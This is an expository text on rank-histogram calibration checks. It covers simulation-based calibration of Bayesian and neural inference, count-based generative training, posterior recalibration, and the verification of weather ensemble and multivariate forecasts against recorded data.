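Correlated draws from a Markov chain can distort the histogram badly. Suppose a chain samples a normal posterior correctly, but successive draws have a correlation of 0.9. If we use two successive draws (K = 2), counts of 0 and 2 each have probability 0.45, and a count of 1 has probability 0.10.

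Talts and colleagues decide how far to thin the chain from its effective sample size, the number of independent draws that would estimate an average equally well:

effective size = n / [1 + 2(ρ₁ + ρ₂ + …)]

Here n is the number of draws, and ρ₁, ρ₂ and so on are the correlations between draws one step apart, two steps apart and so on. If these are 0.9, 0.81 and so on, the divisor is 19. The user keeps every 19th draw, so 100 usable draws require a chain of 1,900. Draws 19 steps apart still have a correlation of 0.14, but with K = 2 each end count now has probability 0.346, close to the correct 0.333.

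When the check covers several parameters, Talts and colleagues use the smallest effective sample size among them. *Amortized Transport-Map Likelihoods for Hierarchical Inverse Problems with Application to Wetting* (2026) follows a similar procedure, taking 200 equally spaced draws from the pooled output of four chains.

A histogram that is still uneven after thinning suggests that the chain is not exploring the whole posterior. Talts and colleagues found an example in a well-known model of eight schools. In one form of the model, the region where the schools barely differ is hard for the chain to enter, and the histogram showed a clear bias. An equivalent form avoids the problem, and its thinned histogram was flat.

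### Software that ignores the data

Suppose the software ignores the data and returns draws from the prior. The true parameter also comes from the prior, so all K + 1 values are independent draws from one distribution and the count is exactly uniform. The software passes the check without using the data, much like the forecaster who relies on the long-run record.

Modrák and colleagues show that this blind spot, which several papers they cite treat as unavoidable, comes from comparing only parameter values. To fix this, they choose a quantity f(θ, y) that depends on both the parameter and the data, calculate it for the true parameter and for each posterior draw, and count how many draws give a lower value. If the software is correct, the true parameter and the draws are exchangeable given the data, so their values of f are too, and the count is still uniform.

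They particularly recommend the likelihood, which is the probability density of the data under a given parameter value. In the normal example, the likelihood is higher the closer θ is to y. A draw from the prior does not depend on y, so the true parameter has the higher likelihood 70 per cent of the time instead of 50. Even with K = 1, about 50 simulated data sets would give an 80 per cent chance of detecting the fault.

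Splitting the counts by the value of y also works. Among data sets with y above zero, the true parameter exceeds a draw from the prior two thirds of the time. Modrák and colleagues credit Prangle and others with checking subsets of the simulated data this way in 2014.

Modrák and colleagues also warn against confusing the count with a different check, which pools the posterior draws from all the simulated data sets and compares them with the prior. Software that got the sign of the posterior mean wrong in the normal example would pass that check, because the pooled draws would still have mean 0 and variance 1. The histogram of counts would show the error as a strong U shape.

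Most users still compute the count for one parameter at a time. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026) reports counts consistent with uniformity for all three parameters across 999 simulated data sets, but notes that the joint posterior could still be wrong. If the software got only the correlation between two parameters wrong, the histogram of counts for each parameter would still be flat, but the counts for their difference would reveal the error.

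A check can fail because of an error in the code that simulates the data, the model as written for the software, or the algorithm, and the failure does not show which is at fault. Passing the check is not evidence that the model describes real data.

### An Ebola simulator

Researchers now commonly use simulation-based calibration to check neural networks that learn to produce posteriors from simulated examples. *Simulation based inference of the ionization history* (2025) applied it to a network that infers properties of the early universe, using 1,986 test simulations and 1,000 draws for each. A version trained on an emulator, a fast substitute for the simulator, was slightly overconfident about all three parameters.

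In *Generative Modeling*, Nareklishvili, Polson and Sokolov (2024) trained networks on 8,000 simulated Ebola outbreaks, each tracked for 56 weeks, to infer the simulator's five parameters from the course of infections. They then tested the networks on another 2,000 outbreaks, taking 500 posterior draws for each. The table compares the coverage of 90 per cent intervals with the results of a chi-square test on 20 bars. The last column uses the chi-square statistic to estimate how far a typical bar is from its expected height after allowing for chance.

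| Parameter | Coverage of 90% interval | Mean count (250 expected) | p-value | Typical error of a bar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transmission probability | 89% | 247.8 | 0.59 | none detected |
| Initial number infected | 88% | 245.9 | 9 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 18% |
| Delay of hospital measures | 90% | 254.2 | 0.014 | 9% |
| Effect of hospital measures | 90% | 246.6 | 0.002 | 11% |
| Reduction in travel | 90% | 251.6 | 0.028 | 8% |

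The mean counts look right, all within about 1.3 standard errors of 250, but the chi-square test rejects uniformity for four of the five parameters. Coverage depends only on the total height of the first and last bars, so it can't show unevenness among the 18 bars between them.

The p-values are less certain than they look because all 10,000 outbreaks came from only 100 sets of parameter values. Many test cases therefore share the same true parameters, and their counts are not independent. The networks may also have been trained on those values, which makes this a weak test of how they would handle new ones.

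For most practical purposes, errors of about 10 per cent in the bars matter less than poor coverage. Nareklishvili and colleagues used default settings to train a normalizing flow, another kind of network, on the same simulations. Its 90 per cent intervals contained the true value only 71 to 84 per cent of the time, depending on the parameter.

### Training a model on the count

A generative adversarial network (GAN) consists of two networks trained against each other. A generator turns random noise into artificial data, and a discriminator learns to distinguish the artificial data from real data. Training can be unstable, and the generator may reproduce only some of the clusters in the data, a failure called mode collapse.

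de Frutos and colleagues replace the discriminator with the count, and call the result the invariant statistical loss. For each real value y, the generator produces K artificial values, and training adjusts the generator to make the counts uniform. The difficulty is that training relies on gradients, which measure how the loss responds to tiny changes in the network. A tiny change in an artificial value usually leaves the count unchanged, so the gradient is almost always zero.

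They therefore replace each yes-or-no comparison with a sigmoid, a smooth curve that rises from 0 to 1:

soft count = σ(α(y − ỹ₁)) + … + σ(α(y − ỹ_K)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

Here ỹ₁ to ỹ_K are the artificial values. A larger α brings the soft count closer to the true count but makes the gradients unstable. Values between 10 and 20 worked in practice. For the seven simulated temperatures and the reading of 14.2 °C, α = 10 gives a soft count of 3.994, compared with a true count of 4.

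The histogram also has to vary smoothly with the soft counts. A soft count a adds exp(−(a − n)²/(2ν²)) to bar n, so it contributes most to the nearest bar and a little to its neighbours. The loss is the distance between the bar heights and 1/(K + 1).

Unlike the true count, the soft count depends on the units of measurement. If the temperatures were in thousands of degrees, every sigmoid would be close to 1/2 and the soft count close to 3.5. At the other extreme, artificial values far from the real data have almost no effect on the gradient. When a poor starting point causes this, de Frutos and colleagues suggest training the generator as a GAN first.

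They also raise K in stages, starting training with a small K, which takes little computation and corrects coarse errors. From time to time they apply Pearson's test to the ordinary counts, and if it does not reject uniformity, they continue training the current network with the next K.

To compare the method with others, they trained generators on 1,000 values from known distributions, with K at most 10. The table gives the largest gap between the true and learned cumulative distribution functions. The Wasserstein GAN and MMD-GAN use variants of adversarial training, and a diffusion model generates data by removing noise step by step.

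| True distribution | Count | GAN | Wasserstein GAN | MMD-GAN | Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.009 | 0.015 | 0.047 | 0.024 | 0.087 |
| Cauchy | 0.006 | 0.082 | 0.030 | 0.026 | 0.023 |
| Pareto | 0.082 | 0.099 | 0.492 | 0.501 | 0.051 |
| Two normals | 0.017 | 0.012 | 0.032 | 0.045 | 0.151 |
| Normal and Pareto | 0.159 | 0.185 | 0.299 | 0.561 | 0.055 |

Training on the count did better than all three adversarial methods in four of these five cases. The diffusion model did better on the two distributions with a Pareto tail, after only 20 passes through the data. Gaps of about 0.01 mean little, because a sample of 1,000 values typically differs by 0.027 from the distribution it was drawn from.

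For time series, the generator also receives a summary of the past from a second network. In forecasts of hourly electricity use a week ahead, the count-trained model had a quantile loss of 0.063 for the median and 0.021 for the 90th percentile, compared with 0.076 and 0.037 for the best competitor, a larger network. But on a series of oil temperatures from electrical equipment, the competitor Autoformer had a lower squared error at all four forecast horizons.

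These successes are a little surprising, because the loss pools counts from different times, and a network that ignored the past could also make the pooled counts uniform. Training on short stretches of data probably helps, since a network that ignored the past would give uneven counts within a stretch. The quantile losses show that the trained model did use the past.

### Heavy tails and several dimensions

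A network with bounded slopes can't turn normal noise into a distribution with much heavier tails. de Frutos, Vázquez and colleagues (2024), in *Robust training of implicit generative models for multivariate and heavy-tailed distributions*, therefore replace the normal noise with

z = (U^(−ξ) − 1)/ξ

where U is uniform between 0 and 1 and ξ sets the heaviness of the tail. With ξ = 1, the probability of exceeding a large value x falls like 1/x, as it does for a Cauchy distribution.

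They tested this on the time between keystrokes and on visits to Wikipedia articles, measuring the area between the true and generated tails on logarithmic scales. The new noise reduced this area from 2.7 to 1.4 for keystrokes and from 8.6 to 1.19 for Wikipedia. The improvement probably comes more from the noise than from the count, which barely changes when the most extreme outcomes move even further out.

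Data with several components have no natural order, so we can't directly count how many artificial observations fall below a real one. Matching each component separately ignores the dependence between them. de Frutos and colleagues choose random directions, project the real and artificial data onto each one, and average the losses. If the projections matched in every direction, the joint distributions would be equal, but training uses only a few directions at a time, often 10 or 20.

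This method works well as preparation for adversarial training. On data with 25 separate clusters, an ordinary GAN reproduced 17.1 on average, while a GAN first trained on the count reproduced 24.6. For images of faces, the same preparation raised a standard measure of diversity from 0.83 to 0.95 but slightly worsened a common measure of image quality.

The paper also reports a test of whether the models generated each handwritten digit equally often. The p-value was 0.062 for the count-trained model and 0.742 for the ordinary GAN. The paper treats the lower value as the better match, but a low p-value is evidence against equal frequencies, so the test does not support the paper's conclusion.

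### Widening a posterior that is too narrow

Networks usually learn from small batches of examples. *Simulation-based inference via telescoping ratio estimation for trawl processes* argues that such training can't reliably enforce calibration, which is a property of all the cases together. It therefore corrects the network after training.

Cai, Greengard and colleagues (2026), in *Approximate posterior recalibration*, propose a simple correction for Bayesian software. They run simulation-based calibration and calculate, for each simulated data set,

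z = (true parameter − posterior mean) / posterior standard deviation

If the software is right, z has standard deviation 1 over many data sets. If the standard deviation is 2, the posteriors are too narrow by a factor of 2. The user then runs the software on the real data and doubles the distance of each draw from the posterior mean. The user can instead search for the factor that makes, say, 90 per cent intervals contain the true parameter 90 per cent of the time.

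Cai and colleagues tested the two methods on a normal model with a known posterior, after making the posterior three times too narrow. The z method gave a factor of 3.08, and the search gave factors between 2.98 and 3.17, depending on the interval.

They then used 1,000 simulated data sets to correct a fast approximation called ADVI on the eight schools model. The z method widened ADVI's posteriors by a factor of 2.48, after which the 90 per cent intervals contained the true value 90.9 per cent of the time. But the accurate posteriors were only about twice as wide as ADVI's. The extra widening compensated for ADVI's posterior means, which were too high for some data sets and too low for others. A rough calculation from these two factors suggests that the means were typically off by 0.7 of an accurate posterior's standard deviation. The correction did not change the means, so the intervals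 had about the right coverage on average but were wider than necessary and often off-centre.

Cai and colleagues acknowledge that the method corrects one quantity at a time, not the joint posterior, and assumes that the model is right. Like the ordinary count, it also fails to detect software that returns the prior. In that case z already has standard deviation 1, so the method changes nothing.

Cai and colleagues show that the correction can make an exact posterior wrong if the true parameters are drawn from the posterior for the real data instead of the prior, in order to focus on plausible values. In the normal example with y = 1, the correct posterior has mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.71. Parameters drawn from it centre on 0.5, but analysing data simulated from them pulls the estimates towards the prior, to about 0.25 on average. The method corrects for this pull as if it were an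 error, and produces a posterior that is shifted and too narrow, with mean 0.75 and standard deviation 0.61.

If the model itself is wrong, the correction needs real cases where the true parameter is known, for example from controlled experiments. In *Flow Matching Calibration for Simulation-Based Inference under Model Misspecification*, Ruhlmann, Arbel and colleagues (2025) use a small set of such cases to train a network that moves draws from the simulation-based posterior towards the true one.

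### Flat histograms after training or correction

Replacing each continuous forecast F(x) with G(F(x)), where G is the cumulative distribution function of the PIT values, makes the histogram flat on the data used to compute G. This happens however poor the original forecasts were, so only new data can test the adjustment.

Even on new data, adjusted forecasts can produce uniform counts and still be poor. The sign-reversed forecaster issues N(−μ, 1) when the outcome comes from N(μ, 1). Over many days, the difference between the outcome and the forecast mean has variance 5. If we widen every forecast to variance 5, the counts become uniform for every K. But the forecast means still have the wrong sign, and the average continuous ranked probability score is 1.26, worse than the 0.80 of the long-run record.

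The uniformity theorem holds however the forecaster arrived at a distribution, so uneven counts on new data are still evidence against a distribution from a trained or corrected model. A flat histogram is weaker evidence for the model after training or correction for flatness, which removes the faults that the histogram would have revealed. Suppose that a right model passes the test 95 per cent of the time and an untrained wrong model passes 5 per cent of the time. A pass then multiplies the odds that the model is right by 19. If training for flatness lets wrong models pass 90 per cent of the time, a pass multiplies the odds by only 1.06.

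A test is more informative if it can detect faults that the training could not remove. A generator trained with K no higher than 10 can keep an error of degree 11. Ten draws can't detect that error at all, but a count with K = 100 retains 27 per cent of its squared size. For a generator trained on random projections, one can count along new directions, and for corrected Bayesian software, one can use the likelihood as the quantity to compare. For the widened sign-reversed forecasts, splitting the days by the forecast's mean is enough to show the fault, because the outcome falls below the middle of the forecast 85 per cent of the time when that mean is above zero.

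## Evidence from recorded forecasts

Archived weather forecasts suit the check well because weather services issue forecasts daily, measure the outcome soon afterwards, and already express each forecast as a few dozen scenarios.

### Weather ensembles as simulated observations

In these archives the K members of an ensemble, typically 20 to 50 runs of one weather model, serve as the simulated observations.

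The members of an ensemble are not drawn from a correct predictive distribution. Scientists at the weather centre vary the starting conditions to try to match the uncertainty about the present state of the atmosphere. If the variations are too small, the members stay too close together. The members also share a model, so if it forms too little cloud, they all tend to be wrong in the same direction. Even if the members are exchangeable with one another, the count is uniformly distributed only if the real atmosphere behaves like one more run of the model.

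Comparing the members with one another does not reveal an error they all share. Suppose the members scatter around their centre with variance 1, and the outcome scatters around the same centre with variance 2 because an independent model error adds another 1. About 13 per cent of outcomes then fall outside the range of 50 members, compared with the 4 per cent expected from a correct forecast. Adding members would not correct this, because each new member has the same error.

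The members of some ensembles are not fully exchangeable even with one another. The French ensemble described below has 16 members with altered starting conditions and one unaltered control member, which can be expected to lie nearer the middle. Neural networks can avoid this problem. *IRENE*, the Italian rainfall model, feeds fresh random noise into its network for each member, so its members are independent draws from one distribution, though that distribution may still be wrong.

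### The European ensemble at 22 German stations

Arnold and colleagues tested the 50-member ensemble of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) against measurements of temperature, wind gusts and precipitation at 22 German stations. The test period ran from 2009 to March 2014, about 1,900 days per station. They used their e-value test, which builds up a stake by betting against the forecasts. They used the first 366 days only to learn the shape of the histogram, then counted the forecasts needed for the stake to grow a hundred-million-fold. For one-day forecasts, the probability of this ever happening with a calibrated ensemble is at most one in a hundred million.

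The table gives the median number of forecasts over the 22 stations, using betabinomial bets.

| Lead time | Precipitation | Temperature | Wind gusts | Range over all stations and variables |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | 19 | 20 | 27 | 10 to 69 |
| 48 hours | 71 | 109 | 151 | 33 to 442 |
| 72 hours | 179 | 419 | 457 | 67 to 1,531 |

The rejection of the ensemble within ten or twenty forecasts also relied on the year of counts the bettor had already seen. The speed still indicates how uneven the counts were. To reach a hundred million in 20 bets, the stake must grow by a factor of about 2.5 per bet. A histogram with flat inner bars and two tall end bars would produce that growth if about half of all outcomes fell outside the range of the 50 members.

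Detection takes longer at longer lead times partly because of the test itself. For three-day forecasts, the test splits the counts into three sequences, so the same unevenness takes about three times as long to detect. For temperature, however, the median detection time rose about twentyfold, so the three-day counts must have been much closer to uniform. By the same calculation, about 17 per cent of outcomes falling outside the range would account for the three-day temperature result.

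### What statistical correction leaves behind

Weather services usually post-process the raw ensemble, correcting it with a formula fitted to past forecasts and outcomes. Arnold and colleagues fitted one to the data up to 2008. For temperature, the formula gives a normal distribution whose mean depends on the average of the ensemble members and whose standard deviation depends on their spread. Even after this correction, many stations had PIT histograms far from uniform in the test period.

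On the island of Heligoland, one-day temperature forecasts were often too cold, but only from January to June. The stake grew only in the first half of each year. The correction had separate parameters for April to September and for October to March, so each set covered three months with the bias and three without.

The wind forecasts for Schwerin show more clearly how a histogram for the whole period can hide bias. Their histogram looks close to flat, and the stake ended near zero, but at the end of 2011 the stake was above ten million. The forecasts were biased throughout, but the bias changed direction at about that time, so the two halves of the record cancelled out. In Mannheim, by contrast, the two-day precipitation forecasts were too narrow throughout, and the stake rose steadily to 100,000.

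A raw ensemble from the Swiss weather service was also much too narrow. Allen and colleagues compared its 21 members with daily mean temperatures at 149 stations in the summers of 2014 to 2020, using about 150,000 pairs of forecasts and observations for each lead time. Post-processing made the histogram far more even. A third forecast, based only on recent temperatures at each station, had the smallest departures from uniformity but was by far the least accurate. Its continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) at three days was 2.37, compared with 1.07 for the raw ensemble and 0.92 for the post-processed ensemble.

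They also looked at hot days separately. To avoid the bias that comes from selecting days by their outcome, they compared each outcome above 25 °C only with the part of the forecast above 25 °C:

[F(y) − F(25)] / [1 − F(25)]

This quantity is uniform over the hot days if the forecasts are right, but it was not uniform for the corrected forecasts. They overestimated how far temperatures would rise above 25 °C, and also how often, though less than the raw ensemble did. Public heat warnings depend on this part of the forecast, and the overall histogram had shown little sign of the problem.

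### Rainfall in the south of France

Pic, Dombry and colleagues (2024), in *Distributional Regression U-Nets for the Postprocessing of Precipitation Ensemble Forecasts*, drew a separate rank histogram for each of 21,504 grid points in the south of France. The forecasts came from a 17-member ensemble and were for three-hour rainfall, 21 hours after the start of each run. The test year ran from November 2022 to October 2023. At each point they applied a test related to the slope and U tests that also covers wave-shaped departures from a flat histogram.

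The study compared the raw ensemble with two kinds of post-processing, both trained on three years of data. The first, a quantile regression forest, uses decision trees to find past days with similar forecasts and takes the rainfall on those days as its predictive distribution. Each grid point has its own forest. In some versions, a formula extends the upper tail beyond the heaviest rain in the training data. The second is a U-Net, a neural network designed for images, which produces the parameters of a distribution at all the grid points at once.

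| Forecast | Points where the test did not reject flatness | Improvement in CRPS over the raw ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| Raw ensemble | 6% | |
| Forest | 93% | 23.5% |
| Forest with extended tail (two versions) | 93% and 94% | 23.2% and 22.7% |
| U-Net, normal distribution cut off at zero | 74% | 22.3% |
| U-Net, shifted gamma distribution | 77% | 22.4% |

If the test ran at the 5 per cent level, correct forecasts would pass at about 95 per cent of points, so the forests did about as well as possible. But a pass at any one point is only modest evidence, because a year of daily forecasts puts only about 20 counts in each of the 18 bars, and the test can easily miss a small fault.

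The U-Nets failed mainly in the areas with the most rain, where their forecasts were slightly too narrow at the upper end. Pic and colleagues suggest that the three years of training data contained too few heavy falls. Even so, the U-Nets were better than the forests at distinguishing cases where rainfall exceeded 10 or 20 millimetres from cases where it did not. The raw ensemble was no better than guessing at 20 millimetres. A forecaster who chose the forests for their larger share of flat histograms would therefore have picked the weaker method for predicting heavy rain.

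### A neural network for the next two hours

IRENE forecasts rain over Italy on a one-kilometre grid, in five-minute steps up to two hours ahead. One of its three versions is trained only to minimise a variant of the CRPS. The other two are also trained against a second network, which is trained to distinguish forecast rain maps from real ones. The comparison includes two older systems, STEPS and DGMR. STEPS carries the latest radar image forward along its current motion and adds random variation. DGMR is a generative network from Google DeepMind, trained on British radar images.

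Every system produced ten members, so each of the 11 bars should have a height of 9.1 per cent.

| System | Main departure from a flat histogram |
|---|---|
| IRENE, all versions | lowest bar about 12% at short lead times, a similar excess in the highest bar after 90 minutes |
| STEPS | highest bar rises to about 15% after two hours |
| DGMR | both end bars between 17% and 20%, inner bars near 6.5% |

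The outcomes thus fell outside the range of DGMR's members 34 to 40 per cent of the time, about twice as often as they should. Nobody had retrained DGMR on Italian data, so this is weak evidence about its design, but it shows what can happen when a network is applied to a climate and a radar system that were not in its training data.

IRENE's typical deviation from uniformity stayed below 1.5 percentage points at every lead time. Some flatness is expected because its training directly rewards calibration, but the test data were new. The second hour is a harder test because IRENE trained on forecasts of up to one hour, yet its histograms remained fairly even. Its CRPS after two hours was about 0.55, compared with 0.64 for STEPS.

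The choice of test cases makes the comparison with STEPS less certain. IRENE's developers selected radar sequences with a probability that rises with average rainfall over the whole sequence, including rain that fell after the forecast began. Selecting by outcome produces too many high counts even for a correct forecast. IRENE could adapt to this because it was trained on sequences chosen the same way, but STEPS had no such training. Some of the excess in STEPS's highest bar may therefore come from the selection, although STEPS was separately adjusted to match the observed distribution of rainfall.

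### Why real records are harder to read

A thermometer measures the temperature at one point, while an ensemble member gives an average over a grid box that may be several kilometres wide. Even a perfect forecast for the grid box would differ from the thermometer reading because of local variation and instrument error. Suppose these have a combined standard deviation of 0.7 °C. If the forecast for the grid box is right and has a standard deviation of 1 °C, about 15 per cent of readings fall in its lowest tenth and as many in its highest. If the forecast's standard deviation is 3 °C, the share in each is only about 11 per cent. The same error matters less when the forecast is wide, which may be one reason the German counts were more even at three days than at one.

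We can restore exchangeability by adding a random error of the same size to every ensemble member before counting. This requires knowing the size of the error and does not remove systematic differences. In Switzerland the model's smoothed mountains can be hundreds of metres higher or lower than the real ones. Allen and colleagues therefore adjust each temperature by 0.6 °C per 100 metres of height difference, so a station 300 metres below the model's surface gets 1.8 °C added to its forecast. The ensemble was still too narrow after this correction.

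The French rainfall records come from radar images corrected partly with rain gauge data. Over the Mediterranean there are no gauges and the nearest radar is far away, so an uneven histogram there could result from errors in the measurements as easily as from errors in the forecast.

Dry weather can make a faulty rainfall forecast look good, because completely dry cases add only randomly assigned ranks to the histogram. If a ten-member ensemble has a lowest bar of 20 per cent in wet cases, and nine cases in ten are completely dry, the lowest bar in the pooled histogram is about 10 per cent, barely above the correct 9.1. Detecting the fault then takes roughly a hundred times as many forecasts as it would if every case were wet. An analyst may discard cases in which all K + 1 values are zero, but may not choose which cases to discard by the outcome alone. In the French study, some of the few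 points where the raw ensemble passed lie over the sea, where rain was scarce. Those passes may be weak evidence that the ensemble forecasts rain well.

Large archives also contain less information than their size suggests. The 150,000 Swiss pairs come from only about 1,070 days, and a warm front that arrives early raises the count at many stations on the same day. If n stations have counts with a correlation of ρ between every pair, their average count is as variable as the average of

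n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

independent stations. For 149 stations and a correlation of 0.2, that is about five. The problem is more severe for IRENE, whose test set has more than a billion pixel values at each lead time but many radar sequences that overlap in both space and time. An ordinary chi-square test on those counts would reject almost any forecast.

For the French map, correlation between points does not change the expected share that pass, but it makes the actual share vary much more. An unusual year could push a whole region over the threshold at once. The gap between 6 and 93 per cent is too large for this to matter, but no conclusion should depend on the difference between 93 and 94.

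### Turning several quantities into one

So far each count has concerned one number, such as the temperature at one place and time. Many decisions depend on several numbers at once. A power company may need to know whether a cold spell will last three days. The forecast for each day could be right while the forecast chance of three cold days in a row is badly wrong.

Whole trajectories or maps have no natural order, so a pre-rank function must first turn each one into a single number. Allen, Ziegel and Ginsbourger (2023), in *Assessing the calibration of multivariate probabilistic forecasts*, point out that almost any function will do. It may use all K + 1 trajectories, as long as it treats the realised one exactly like the others. If the trajectories are exchangeable, the count is then uniformly distributed, just as it is for exchangeable single values.

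Thorarinsdottir, Scheuerer and Heinz (2013), in *Assessing the Calibration of High-Dimensional Ensemble Forecasts Using Rank Histograms*, proposed two such functions. Both begin by ranking the K + 1 values separately at each time. The average rank is the mean of a trajectory's ranks over all times. Band depth measures how central the trajectory is. At each time it multiplies the number of values above the trajectory by the number below it, and then averages the products. (Their version adds a constant, which does not affect the order.)

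Here is a small example with three simulated trajectories, in degrees Celsius:

| Trajectory | Noon | 6 pm | Midnight | Ranks | Average rank | Band depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated 1 | 12 | 10 | 7 | 1, 2, 2 | 1.7 | 1.3 |
| Simulated 2 | 14 | 9 | 8 | 2, 1, 3 | 2.0 | 1.3 |
| Simulated 3 | 15 | 13 | 6 | 3, 3, 1 | 2.3 | 1.3 |
| Realised | 16 | 14 | 9 | 4, 4, 4 | 4.0 | 0 |

The realised trajectory is warmer than all the others throughout, so it has the highest average rank and the lowest band depth. Its count is 3 by average rank and 0 by band depth. If it had been the coldest throughout, both counts would have been 0. Average rank therefore distinguishes a warm bias from a cold one, unlike band depth. However, if a forecast is too warm by day and too cold by night, the errors may cancel in the average rank.

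### Right at every hour, wrong over three days

Correct forecasts for single times can add up to a wrong forecast. Suppose 12 successive temperatures are each normal with variance 1, and the correlation is 0.8 between neighbours, 0.64 between temperatures two steps apart, and so on. A forecaster issues the right distribution for each time but draws the 12 values independently. All 12 histograms are flat. But warm and cold errors largely cancel over the 12 simulated times, while in reality a warm error tends to persist. The mean of the 12 real temperatures therefore has a standard deviation 2.4 times as large as the forecast implies, and it falls in the forecast's lowest tenth 30 per cent of the time.

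Thorarinsdottir and colleagues found the same effect in real temperature forecasts for Berlin's Tegel airport. They used forecasts from the 50-member ECMWF ensemble, at six-hour steps up to three days ahead, on 823 days between October 2010 and December 2012. The raw members were too cold and too close together at all 12 lead times. To correct this, they fitted a regression to the previous 50 days at each lead time and built 50 new members by adding errors of the size seen on those days. The separate histograms for each lead time were then nearly flat.

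They linked the 12 lead times in three ways:

1. Draw the errors independently for each lead time.
2. Draw them independently, then rearrange the values to follow the order of the raw members. If a raw member was third warmest at 6 hours and tenth warmest at 12 hours, its replacement gets the third and tenth warmest corrected values. This method is called ensemble copula coupling.
3. Draw all 12 errors together from a normal distribution with the correlations of past errors.

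Rearranging values within a lead time leaves that lead time's histogram unchanged, and all three methods gave similar results for single times, but their results for whole trajectories differed greatly. With independent errors, the average rank histogram was U-shaped and the band depth histogram had too many low counts, because real trajectories stayed warmer or colder than forecast for longer than the simulated ones. Ensemble copula coupling removed much of this fault, although the real trajectories were still somewhat too far from the centre. The third method's histograms were the closest to uniform.

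"Closest to uniform" is a judgement by eye. With 823 days and 51 possible counts, each count should occur about 16 times, typically varying by about 4 through chance. Thorarinsdottir and colleagues note that a formal test is difficult because the three-day trajectories overlap from one day to the next. The difference between independent and linked errors is clear, but the remaining faults of the third method could be larger than they look.

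### Choosing what to look at

Every pre-rank function misses some kinds of forecast error. Thorarinsdottir and colleagues simulated trajectories of 15 values in which the forecast had the wrong correlations. When the true correlation was alternately higher and lower than the forecast's as the time gap grew, the errors cancelled in the average rank and its histogram was flat, but band depth showed the error. Average rank showed the error most clearly when the true correlation persisted over longer time gaps than the forecast's.

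An older function counts how many trajectories lie at or below a given one at every time. Trajectories usually cross, so when there are many times, hardly any stay below another throughout, and most have the same count. With 15 times, the histogram based on this function looked close to uniform even though the forecasts had only half the right standard deviation. Random tie-breaking produced almost all of this apparent calibration. In the Berlin forecasts with independent errors, at least half of the 51 trajectories tied for the lowest count every day.

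Allen and colleagues recommend simpler functions that each measure one property. For a map of wind speeds, these could be the mean over the map, the variance over the map, or the share of points above some threshold. For dependence between neighbouring points they use

− (half the average squared difference between neighbours) / (variance over the map)

A smooth map gets a high value because its neighbouring points differ little. If the realised map usually has a higher value than the simulated ones, the forecast underestimates how closely neighbouring points vary together.

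Allen and colleagues applied these pre-rank functions to five-day ECMWF forecasts of wind speed at 1,056 grid points in central Europe, with 11 members and 1,045 test days. The outcomes came from a reanalysis, which reconstructs past weather on a grid by combining observations with a weather model. At single points the raw ensemble was slightly too narrow, and post-processing corrected this. The mean and variance over the map were already fairly well calibrated in the raw forecasts, but the dependence between neighbouring grid points was far too weak. Ensemble copula coupling did not help, because it copies the order of the raw members, including their faulty dependence. The Schaake shuffle, which copies the order from past observed maps instead, reduced the fault but did not remove it. After allowing for the use of three pre-rank functions, a sequential test at the 5 per cent level rejected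 calibration of the dependence in all three sets of maps. Allen and colleagues expect that every method would have looked worse in a comparison with weather stations.

The counts at single pixels are nearly uniform for all three versions of IRENE, even though their rain maps have the wrong amount of spatial variability. After two hours, the first version has only about a sixteenth of the observed variability at scales of around 16 kilometres, so its maps look blurred. The two versions trained against a second network have about ten times too much variability at 4 kilometres, so their maps are full of speckle. A pre-rank function that measures differences between neighbouring pixels should easily separate the three versions.

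Using more functions helps only if they measure different things. In the wind forecasts, the counts from average rank and from the mean over the map had a correlation of 0.95, so the second histogram added almost nothing to the first. Band depth was nearly uncorrelated with the others, which makes it a useful addition, but it would not have been enough by itself, because the post-processed wind maps passed the band depth test and failed the dependence test.
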